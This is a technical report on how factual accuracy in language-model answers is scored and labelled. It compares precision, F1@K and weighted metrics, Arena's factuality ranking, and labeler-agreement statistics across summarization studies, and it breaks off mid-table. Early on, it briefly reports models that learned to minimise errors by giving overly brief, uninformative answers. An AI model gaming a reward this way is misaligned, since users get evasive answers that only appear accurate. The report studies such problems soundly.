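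With this exception, B beats C, because it answers the question and its one error is minor. C probably beats A, whose error is too serious to count as slightly less truthful. If the question had been about the dose of a medicine, the exception would not apply and C would beat B. These rankings seem close to how a careful person would weigh the three responses, but they depend on how each labeler interprets "much" and "slightly".

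### Precision and a target number of claims

Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, is 0.90 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for C. Calculating it requires no opinion about which claims matter, and a program can do it once the claims are labeled. The wrong number of planets lowers A's score by only a tenth.

Precision does not measure completeness, so models trained to avoid errors can score well by saying little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to minimize errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

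Adding 1 to the denominator discourages this. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines FactGRPO, a training method whose reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The added 1 lowers the score less when a response makes more claims, so if two responses have equal precision, the one with more claims scores higher. With this reward, A scores 0.82, and B and C each score 0.67.

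The more common remedy is to combine precision with a target number of true claims, $K$. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted this measure, called F1@K, from an earlier evaluation method, SAFE. If a response has $S$ supported claims out of $T$, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. $R_K$ stands for recall, the share of the desired information that the response supplies. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a response needs both precision and recall to score well.

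With $K = 8$, response A scores 0.95. Its precision is 0.90, and it has full recall because its nine true claims exceed the target. B has a recall of 4/8 and scores 0.62. C, the brief response that ranked first on precision, now ranks last, with a recall of 2/8 and a score of 0.40.

The result depends heavily on $K$. If the target is two claims, C has full recall and scores 1.00, ahead of A at 0.95 and B at 0.89. But no value of $K$ can put B ahead of A, because A has higher precision and more true claims. F1@K penalizes responses that say too little, but it cannot account for A giving the wrong answer.

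In *VERISCORE*, $K$ is the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in the same subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses F1@K as its main measure, takes the median number of *supported* claims instead. Both versions base $K$ on what the tested models write, so testing wordier models would raise $K$ and lower the score of any response that falls short of it.

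In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) calculate recall from all the claims in a response, true or false. By this method, B's false claim about Venus counts towards its recall and raises its F1@8 from 0.62 to 0.70. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Some researchers no longer use the target $K$. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. This describes each response more fully, but someone still has to decide which response is better when one has higher precision and the other has more supported claims.

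Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that models' behavior can't show how many facts a good response should contain, because that depends on the question and the level of detail requested. They retrieved documents about each question and had a language model extract a list of reference facts from them. Recall is the share of these facts that the response covers. An AI judge also rated each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and these ratings can serve as weights.

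Their results show that making many more claims can add little recall. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and reached 44.4% recall with 28.6% precision. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per fact and reached 42.6% recall with 38.6% precision.

The absolute figures need more caution. All six models had precision below 15% on biographies. For every model and dataset, the largest group of claims was those the retrieved documents didn't support, and far fewer claims contradicted the documents. Many of the unsupported claims could be true, so the low precision may partly reflect gaps in the evidence.

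### More weight on the main claim

None of these counts gives more weight to the number of planets than to a detail about Jupiter. To measure the effect of ignoring importance, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions. It then made two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false. For example, an answer that correctly called Geronimo an Apache leader became one that called him a Sioux leader.

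For questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key information lowered average precision only from 82.6% to 76.6%. A drop of roughly this size is expected, because the answers averaged 22 claims and one more false claim lowers precision by about 4.5 points. When the model left the key information out, precision was nearly unchanged at 82.8%.

Wanner and colleagues then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, whether or not it was true. A vital claim is close to what this report calls a main claim, although an answer could have several. Precision on vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key information was false. It hardly changed when that information was missing, because leaving out the answer doesn't add a false claim.

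Under a pass-or-fail rule, a response fails if any vital claim is unsupported. This rule failed 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered answers surely contained real errors, and each answer had about four vital claims, any of which could make it fail. GPT-4o wrote and altered the answers and also ranked and checked the claims, so the same blind spots could affect every step.

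A less drastic option is to keep all the claims and give the main one more weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses the general form, in which each claim $i$ has a weight $w_i$:

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_{\text{true claims}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all claims}} w_i}$$

If the main claim has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, A has 9 units of true weight out of 14, or 0.64, and B has 8 out of 9, or 0.89. B, which has the right answer, now ranks above A, and would do so with any weight above about 1.9 on the main claim. But C has no false claims, so it scores 1.00 whatever the weight.

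C falls behind only if the weights also apply to recall. Suppose the reference facts are the correct number of planets, with a weight of 5, and nine details, with a weight of 1 each. Suppose also that the nine details include every true detail in the three responses. Weighted recall is then 9/14 for A, 8/14 for B and 2/14 for C. The harmonic mean of weighted precision and weighted recall is 0.64 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C. This ranks B, the correct answer, first and C, the evasive one, last.

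However, with a weight of 4 instead of 5, A scores 0.69 and B 0.67, so the wrong answer wins again. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear where the weights should come from, and suggest that they would have to match users' preferences and might vary by question type or topic. Choosing weights is even harder for open-ended questions. In answers to requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", GPT-4o labeled an average of 11 out of 29 claims vital, and it is hard to argue that someone's birthplace matters either more or less than their occupation.

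*Eat Your Precision* (2026) changes what counts towards precision instead. A piece of text counts only if it is factually correct and necessary. The final score is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the share of listed requirements that the response meets. By this standard, C's remarks about how planets form would probably earn nothing, and A would lose credit for details the user didn't need. But "necessary" is a judgment about usefulness, so the factual score would also measure usefulness.

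The table below applies the rules to the three responses. They produce five of the six possible orders.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point accuracy scale with a cap | 4 | 5 | 7 | C, B, A |
| InstructGPT evaluation instructions | – | – | – | B, C, A |
| Factual precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| F1@8 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| Precision, main claim weighted 5 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.00 | C, B, A |
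| Precision and recall, main claim weighted 5 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.25 | B, A, C |

### When the criteria form a cycle

A rule that gives each response a single number always produces a consistent order, though the order may be bad. If people instead compare responses on several criteria and prefer the one that wins on most of them, the order may be inconsistent.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
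|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | C | A | B |
| Coverage (number of true claims) | A | B | C |
| Main answer (right, then absent, then wrong) | B | C | A |

A beats B on precision and coverage. B beats C on coverage and the main answer. C beats A on precision and the main answer. Each response therefore wins one comparison and loses the other, both by two criteria to one. No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox.

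Suppose three labelers each care about one of these criteria, and all three label every pair. Each response then wins three of its six comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best when all three scores are equal, so it predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the labelers split two to one each time. A reward model trained on only these labels would give A, B and C equal scores, and no one could tell from those scores that the labelers had clear and opposed reasons.

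If labelers see only some of the pairs, the ranking can depend on which pairs happen to be chosen. When most labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, labels for the first two pairs rank A first, while labels for the last two rank B first and A last, even though the labelers and their opinions are the same.

In the InstructGPT project, each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Because a ranking puts all the responses in one order, a single labeler's judgments can't form a cycle. But the labeler still has to resolve the conflict between the criteria, and the ranking doesn't record how. Combining several labelers' rankings by majority vote can also produce a cycle.

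The planets example was built to produce a cycle, so it doesn't show how often real labels form one. A fixed formula avoids cycles, but only because its author has decided in advance how many true details make up for a wrong answer.

### Arena's factuality ranking

Arena is a website where visitors compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. It had ranked models by these votes, but reasoned that votes may not always reflect factual errors because checking claims by hand is slow. In 2026, it added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking.

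Arena draws a random sample of comparisons, which it calls battles. It extracts the individual claims from both responses and keeps only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." A system of AI agents then searches the web for evidence and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a separate set of claims with verified labels.

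Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each response. If the averages are $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, the factual result of the battle is

$$y = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{p}_1 - \bar{p}_2}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 1 is a clear win for the first response. The constant $\tau$ determines how much a given gap counts, and Arena chose it so that the factual results vary as much as the human votes do.

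Responses without checkable claims need separate rules:

| Checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| In both responses | The formula above |
| In one response, and true on the whole | Tie |
| In one response, and false on the whole | The response with the claims loses |
| In neither response | The battle counts only towards the human votes |

A model therefore never loses on factuality for declining to make claims. Arena relies on human votes to penalize evasive or unhelpful responses.

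Finally, Arena fits one rating per model to both kinds of result. With $L_{\text{votes}}$ as the Bradley–Terry loss on the human votes, $L_{\text{fact}}$ as the same loss on the factual results, and $w$ as the weight on factuality, the combined loss has the form

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{fact}} + \text{a small penalty on large ratings}$$

Arena sets $w$ to 0.25. Its effect is easiest to see with only two models. If each loss is an average over its battles and the small penalty is ignored, the loss is lowest when the first model's predicted chance of winning is

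$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = 0.75\,h + 0.25\,f$$

where $h$ is its share of the human votes and $f$ is its average factual result. A model that wins 55% of the votes falls behind its rival if its average factual result is below 0.35. One that wins 60% falls behind only below 0.20. Arena expects the 25% weight to make it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to top the ranking. That seems plausible where the leading models are close in human votes, but a model with a large lead could keep it despite many more errors.

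Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why the weight on factuality isn't 100%. The checking is "very pedantic", and most people would rather have a long, helpful response that is 90% true than a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. Arena's default ranking still excludes factuality.

The factual part of the method is essentially factual precision, with probabilities in place of true and false. If the search agents judged every claim in the planets example correctly and with full confidence, A would beat B and C would beat both. Oddly, under the rule for missing claims, a response with no checkable claims would only tie with A, because A's claims are true on the whole, while C would beat A by adding two true statements that don't answer the question.

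Arena has labeled over 2 million claims this way, from about 130,000 battles in its general text ranking and 40,000 in its ranking of models with web search. In the text battles, responses averaged 5 claims, and 87% of the claims were true. With search, they averaged nearly 10 claims, and 89% were true. Responses to legal and government questions had the lowest share of true claims.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the human preference score and the factuality score. Most of the models with the highest preference scores fell as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Nearly every company's preference scores have risen over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI had also steadily improved on factuality.

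Arena produced all of these factual labels with an automated system. If the search agents repeatedly get some kind of claim wrong, models that make such claims will rank too high or too low. Noise in the labels would also weaken the correlation with human votes. The correlation compares whole models, so it can't show whether a voter noticed an error in a particular response and preferred that response anyway.

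## How far labelers agree about summaries

Any rule for ranking mixed responses depends on labelers applying it the same way. Researchers test this by giving several labelers the same item and comparing their labels. Labelers who agree can all be wrong, but if two of them choose different summaries from the same pair, at least one has not followed whatever standard the researchers intended. Much of the evidence comes from summaries, which labelers can check against the source text.

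### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. Whether a figure is high depends on the number of options and how common each label is. Two people who choose at random between two summaries agree half the time, and with four summaries they agree a quarter of the time. If each instead marks a random 10% of summaries as containing errors, they agree on 82% of the summaries, nearly all of which neither person marked.

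Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance between two labelers, given how often each one uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two labelers. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, with $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat ratings of 1 and 5 as further apart than ratings of 4 and 5.

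The table shows two invented cases in which a pair of labelers checks 200 summaries for errors.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both labelers marked an error | 5 | 85 |
| Only the first did | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second did | 15 | 15 |
| Neither did | 165 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.17 | 0.70 |

The labelers disagree about 30 summaries in both cases, but when errors are rare, nearly all their agreement comes from summaries that neither marked. At least one labeler marked 35 summaries, and both marked only 5 of those. A third labeler who passed all 200 without reading them would agree with each of the first two 90% of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0 with either.

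In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), the error labels for summaries of texts from PubMed, a database of medical research, were so lopsided that chance agreement rose and kappa fell, so the researchers also published raw agreement. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) also gives both figures. Three labelers checked 4,190 sentences from summaries of long documents, with a kappa of 0.52 and raw agreement of 84%. The raw figure is the share of labelers who chose the most common label for a sentence. This is a generous measure, because three people choosing between two labels cannot score below 67%.

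*Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization* (2017) follows a convention that treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and one from 0.667 to 0.80 as marginal. Few of the studies below reach even 0.667.

### From 38% to 77%

In an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers a Reddit post with four summaries and asked them to pick the best. The labelers worked through Scale AI, a labeling company. Afterwards, two of the researchers labeled 100 of the same items themselves. A labeler and a researcher picked the same summary 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. (This figure comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46%, which the appendix lists as the rate between two labelers, so the main text probably repeats the wrong row.)

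The model trained on these labels copied whole sentences from the posts 71% of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary 55% of the time.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But labelers had instructions to penalize information that wasn't in the post, and none about copying. Confirming that a sentence is copied is much quicker than judging whether it makes a good summary, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, later wrote that the labelers considered the results high-quality but the researchers considered them fairly low-quality.

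Labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, and quality control may have contributed to this. Scale tested its freelancers on items where several trusted labelers had agreed, and only sometimes against the researchers' labels. This would favor freelancers who shared the trusted group's habits. Labels also went into training as they arrived, so the reward model might already have been trained on a poor labeler's work by the time Scale identified that person.

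For their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches between rounds of model training. They recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, the researchers immediately showed them which summary they had chosen themselves and why. The researchers kept only the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

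After that, between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they had disagreed. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or sometimes on a video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

The table below compares the two projects. The figures in brackets rescale each percentage as kappa does, so that guessing scores 0.

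| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two labelers | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |
| Two researchers | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |

On the rescaled figures, agreement between labelers and researchers roughly tripled, while agreement between researchers hardly changed, so the task probably didn't become much easier. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the summaries and the 2020 figures for agreement with researchers leave out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Pay, training, feedback and batching also changed together, so the results can't show which mattered most.

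Labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, while researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the gap could easily be noise. The 77% also comes from summaries written by a single model. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers matched researchers about 73% of the time, ranging from 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

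Discussion greatly increased agreement among researchers. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed, or one of them may have given way. Labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room, but they made most choices alone.

### What 72% agreement implies about each labeler

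A simple model gives an idea of how reliable one label is. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each person finds it with the same probability $q$, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 72% of the time,

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.72, \qquad \text{so } q \approx 0.83$$

Each labeler is then wrong about one time in six. With three labelers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

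$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

A researcher in this model is also right only 83% of the time. The majority agrees with the researcher when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 0.78$.

Part of Stiennon and colleagues' data had enough repeated labels to test this. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, very close to the prediction.

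The result also counts against a more pessimistic explanation, in which 44% of comparisons are so clear that everyone agrees and people choose at random on the rest. Two people would again agree 72% of the time, but the majority choice of three labelers would also be random on the unclear comparisons, so it would match a researcher no more often than a single labeler does. The rise to 77% suggests that many of the harder comparisons had an answer that people tended towards and sometimes missed. The figures don't show whether that answer was correct, since they would look the same if labelers and researchers all overlooked the same error.

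Adding more labelers has limited value by this measure. Even a panel that was always right would match a researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher makes mistakes too. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label each for more comparisons instead of three labels each for fewer. They also tried removing low-confidence labels and labelers with poor agreement, but neither made the reward model more accurate, evidently because the weaker labels still contained useful information.

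### Agreement about factual errors

Asking only about factual errors should make the task easier, since labelers no longer have to weigh accuracy against coverage. The results are mixed.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, asked paid online labelers whether each sentence in a summary was correct given the news article. Most sentences were correct and some errors were subtle, so labelers had to read very carefully to catch them. To find out how many labelers they needed, the researchers collected 14 labels for each of 140 sentences. They combined these labels using a statistical model that gives more weight to labelers who seem reliable, then compared the results with labels that two members of their lab had agreed on.

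With three labelers per sentence, the group's agreement with the lab was already substantial, with a kappa above roughly 0.6. Kappa leveled off at 0.74 with nine labelers, which cost $1.80 per summary at $0.20 per labeler. Two individual labelers would presumably agree with each other less than the group of nine agreed with the lab.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, cite this result as showing that agreement between labelers reached 0.75 only with 12 labels per item, which makes the finding look worse than it was. They also tried to crowdsource labels, but judged the agreement and quality too low to be reliable, so they labeled the 1,434 sentences in their development and test sets themselves.

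Agreement also depends on the type of error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the DeFacto dataset, people checked one-sentence summaries of news articles for added information (extrinsic errors) and distorted information (intrinsic errors). For example, one summary said that a disputed scene of snakes chasing an iguana came from *Planet Earth II*, but the article never mentioned that title. Three labelers checked each of 100 summaries, and alpha was 0.56 for added information and 0.19 for distorted information.

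Part of this gap arises because, at the same raw agreement, alpha is lower for a rarer label. Across the full dataset, 59% of summaries added something and 22% distorted something. If the 100 repeated summaries had the same rates, the two alphas correspond to raw agreement of about 78% for additions and 72% for distortions. At 78% raw agreement, distortions would still have had an alpha of only 0.37. So rarity explains about half the gap, and labelers' greater difficulty in agreeing about distortions explains the rest. That difficulty is plausible, since a labeler can search an article for a missing title but has to understand both texts to notice that a summary has changed the article's meaning.

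Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking people to describe or correct the problems in a summary, since two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst might still accept each other's complaints. The DeFacto labelers wrote corrections, and those by different people scored 72 on a 0-to-100 measure of shared words. But people changed so few words that corrected summaries also scored 76 against the originals, so the 72 is weak evidence that they made the same change. When asked for the sentence in the article that supported their judgment, labelers chose the same one only 44% of the time.

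Two labelers agreed more closely in *GenAudit* (2024), with a kappa of 0.63 for the words they removed or replaced in 232 summaries.

Experts can agree with each other less than crowd labelers do. In *SummEval* (2020), a study of summary ratings on several qualities including factual consistency, crowd labelers had an alpha of 0.49, while experts had 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The crowd labelers' higher initial agreement didn't mean their labels were better, because they tended to give a summary similar scores for every quality and in one example treated fluency errors as factual errors.

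### Ranking against rating

A common argument for preference labels is that people compare responses more consistently than they rate them. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tested this for factual consistency in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021). They took 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with four model-written summaries of each article. Some labelers rated every summary from 1 to 5. Others chose only the most and least factually consistent of the four, a method called best-worst scaling. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two.

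The researchers also tried a 10-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which labelers scored the gap between best and worst. They calculated alpha for individual summaries and split-half reliability for the scores of whole models. Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from two separate halves of the labels.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, XSum |
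|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling clearly did better than ratings on CNN/DailyMail. Most of those summaries were fairly accurate and received a 4 or 5, so the ratings hardly distinguished them, while best-worst scaling forced labelers to choose between them. The XSum summaries differed more in quality, and the advantage nearly disappeared there.

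Even the best alphas are very low. In the basic best-worst task on CNN/DailyMail, the three labelers did not all place a summary in the same position in 75% of cases, compared with 84% expected from random choices. The labels were still good enough to compare models because individual errors tend to cancel out over 100 articles, although split-half figures based on four models need some caution. Alpha is more relevant than the split-half figures to preference labels used in training, because each of those labels concerns one pair of texts.

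Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no advantage in comparing pairs of responses over rating each one. They used 720 pairs of chat responses from Anthropic's preference data. The 33 labelers, recruited through a graduate course, rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses in each pair. The ratings also implied a choice when one response scored higher than the other. Two labelers agreed on 59% of direct choices and 54% of implied ones, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38. When "no preference" from either labeler also counted as agreement, the figures were 81% for direct choices and 86% for implied ones.

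These results don't necessarily contradict those of Tang and colleagues. The students used the whole rating scale fairly evenly, so they had less to gain from being forced to choose. They also judged general quality, which the instructions deliberately left undefined, and the responses weren't summaries. The format did affect which items labelers disagreed about. Most items with strong disagreement in one format had little in the other, and a labeler's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time.

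Labelers can also disagree about how to judge pairs in which both summaries contain errors. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), three labelers compared 50 pairs for factuality and could also mark two summaries as equally factual or equally non-factual. Kappa was only 0.31. The guidelines told labelers to prefer the summary with fewer errors, but some just marked both as non-factual. Kappa was 0.62 on the pairs where all three chose a winner. These were probably the clearest pairs, so removing the tie option wouldn't necessarily double agreement.

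### What disagreement can mean

Some labelers are careless. For *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a study of automatic summaries of medical trials, the researchers tried out three candidate labelers with medical training. Those they rejected gave every summary high scores, even when it blatantly contradicted the reference. The successful candidate reached a weighted kappa of 0.54 with the researchers on factuality, which they considered reasonable for the hardest part of the task. Raw agreement would be a poor way to catch careless labelers if most summaries were accurate, as in the invented example of the labeler who passed all 200 summaries.

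Careful labelers can also disagree because they weigh accuracy and coverage differently, which may explain the four-to-three split over the wedding dress summaries. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to be consistent themselves when every summary had some fault. They doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the problems this causes. An average would reflect the weighting that was more common among the labelers, and a different group might produce a different answer.

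Labelers can also appear to disagree when their judgments barely differ. In the 2017 study of online debates, agreement among labelers who picked out the important sentences was low (an alpha of 0.27), partly because several sentences made the same point and people chose different ones.

A labeler may also have no settled preference. In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once on a 100-point scale and changed the rating by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases (57%) to people having no real opinion, and 14 (32%) to people forming an opinion on the spot. These shares cover only ratings that changed, so they don't show how common either problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences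 when one response is clearly better.

Labelers can also change their judgments of factual consistency over time. Tang and colleagues asked 43 labelers to repeat 860 of their labels after a week, and the 5-point ratings changed by an average of 0.92. By comparison, the average scores of the best and worst models on CNN/DailyMail differed by only 0.16. Some labelers may have changed their minds about the facts, while others may have found the same errors but judged them more or less severely.

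Showing labelers the same items again can help separate these explanations. A labeler who consistently values coverage over accuracy should make the same choice a week later, while one without a settled preference often won't. But the rejected candidates in the medical study would probably also appear consistent, since they could give every summary a high score again.

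## Errors that agreeing labelers miss, and how to find them

Labelers who agree can share a mistake, because an error that one person overlooks is often one that others overlook too.

Chen and colleagues found a hint of this in their study of answers based on long source texts. After two rounds of training, a single labeler gave a sentence the right label about 77% of the time, and a label that two people agreed on was right 89% of the time. If labelers erred independently and had only one wrong label to choose from, the share of agreed labels that were right would be

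$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.92$$

The labelers had three wrong labels to choose from, so independent mistakes would have matched less often and the share would have been even higher. The gap is small, but the remaining 11% are hard to find. In the first round of labeling, Chen and colleagues gave each sentence to two people and added more, up to six in all, only when the two disagreed, so a sentence that both had wrongly passed never reached a third person.

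### High agreement on incomplete labels

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured how much agreeing labelers can miss. OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote three summaries of each of 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, so labelers could read them in full. A summary counted as faithful if it neither misrepresented the story nor added unsupported details. Labelers ignored general remarks about the story's themes.

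The share of summaries that passed depended heavily on who labeled them. Four people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and four from Upwork each judged all 96 summaries. A summary passed if at least three of the four people in a group called it faithful. The Mechanical Turk group passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork group passed 64%. According to the paper's text, the researchers themselves passed 45%, but its tables imply that they rejected 45% (43 of 96) and passed 55%. The text probably gives the rejection rate by mistake.

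Three Upwork labelers who had completed a short test produced the main labels. They judged every sentence and explained each error they marked. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence. They found 35 unfaithful summaries, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Researchers usually treat labels with that much agreement as ground truth.

Subbiah and colleagues ran two more searches for missed errors. In one, three of the researchers judged all the summaries without seeing the earlier labels and settled their disagreements by discussion, which took about ten hours. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the labelers had passed, but missed 11 that the labelers had caught. In the other, three new Upwork labelers judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors written by GPT-4. They rejected 36 summaries that the first labelers had passed.

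The researchers then reviewed these 36 rejections by hand and upheld 21 of them, judging by the paper's tables. They had already caught most of the 21 in their own reading, so the search with GPT-4 added only 6 summaries that nobody had found. In the merged labels, 60 summaries are unfaithful and 36 are faithful.

| Search | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries rejected | Share of the 60 found |
|---|---|---|---|
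| Three labelers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 58% |
| Three researchers, with discussion | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 72% |
| Three labelers with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 65, of which 15 wrongly | 83% |

The groups that agreed least found the most errors. Their agreement was low partly because they judged whole summaries, which usually lowers agreement. But the three researchers were careful and experienced in this field, and all three still initially gave the same verdict on only 46% of the summaries.

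All the labelers tended to catch errors about a story's main events. The errors they missed were mostly in small details or subtle changes of meaning. In one story, a man invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day so that he can kill her and eat her heart. One summary says that he "dreams of finding love", and the sentence-by-sentence labelers accepted this description. Only the labelers who had GPT-4's suggestions noticed that another summary had merged two characters. In the story, one man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man.

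The incomplete labels also distorted a comparison between people and software. Subbiah and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of two figures: the share of faithful summaries that a checker judges correctly and the share of unfaithful ones. Against the first labels, the researchers scored 69% and the best automated checker scored 67%. Against the merged labels, the researchers scored 86% and the automated checker scored 65%. The merged labels favor the researchers, who helped make them. Still, a reader who saw only the first comparison could have concluded that the software was about as good as an expert.

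High kappas can also come from an easier task. Two labelers in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 on responses from 17 models, which the paper cites as proof of reliability. These labelers had a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question. Their agreement is good evidence that they compared responses with the answers consistently, but both would have repeated any mistake in those answers.

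### Medical answers

Stories leave more room for interpretation than facts that a labeler can look up, but labelers also miss many factual errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) introduce MDHJudgments, a dataset of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split the answers into sections at line breaks and studied the 1,741 sections that every labeler agreed contained a claim.

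The first-pass labelers were medical professionals, students training for medical jobs, and AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for sections. Pairs of labelers gave the same verdict on a section 85% of the time, nearly always because neither had marked an error. There were only 6 sections in which every labeler marked an error.

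When labelers disagree, a low alpha doesn't show who is right. Someone who marks an error alone may be mistaken, or may be the only one who read carefully. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication, a second review that settles disputed or suspected errors. The first-pass labelers had disagreed on 402 of these. Another 389 were sections that no person had marked but that GPT-5 had flagged when it was used to look for factual errors. The remaining 43 were in neither group.

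A group of medical experts and a group of fact-checkers, both recruited through the research platform Prolific, each reviewed all 834 sections. The medical experts relied mainly on their training, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind, and some had two.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error | 692 sections (83%) | 596 sections (71%) |
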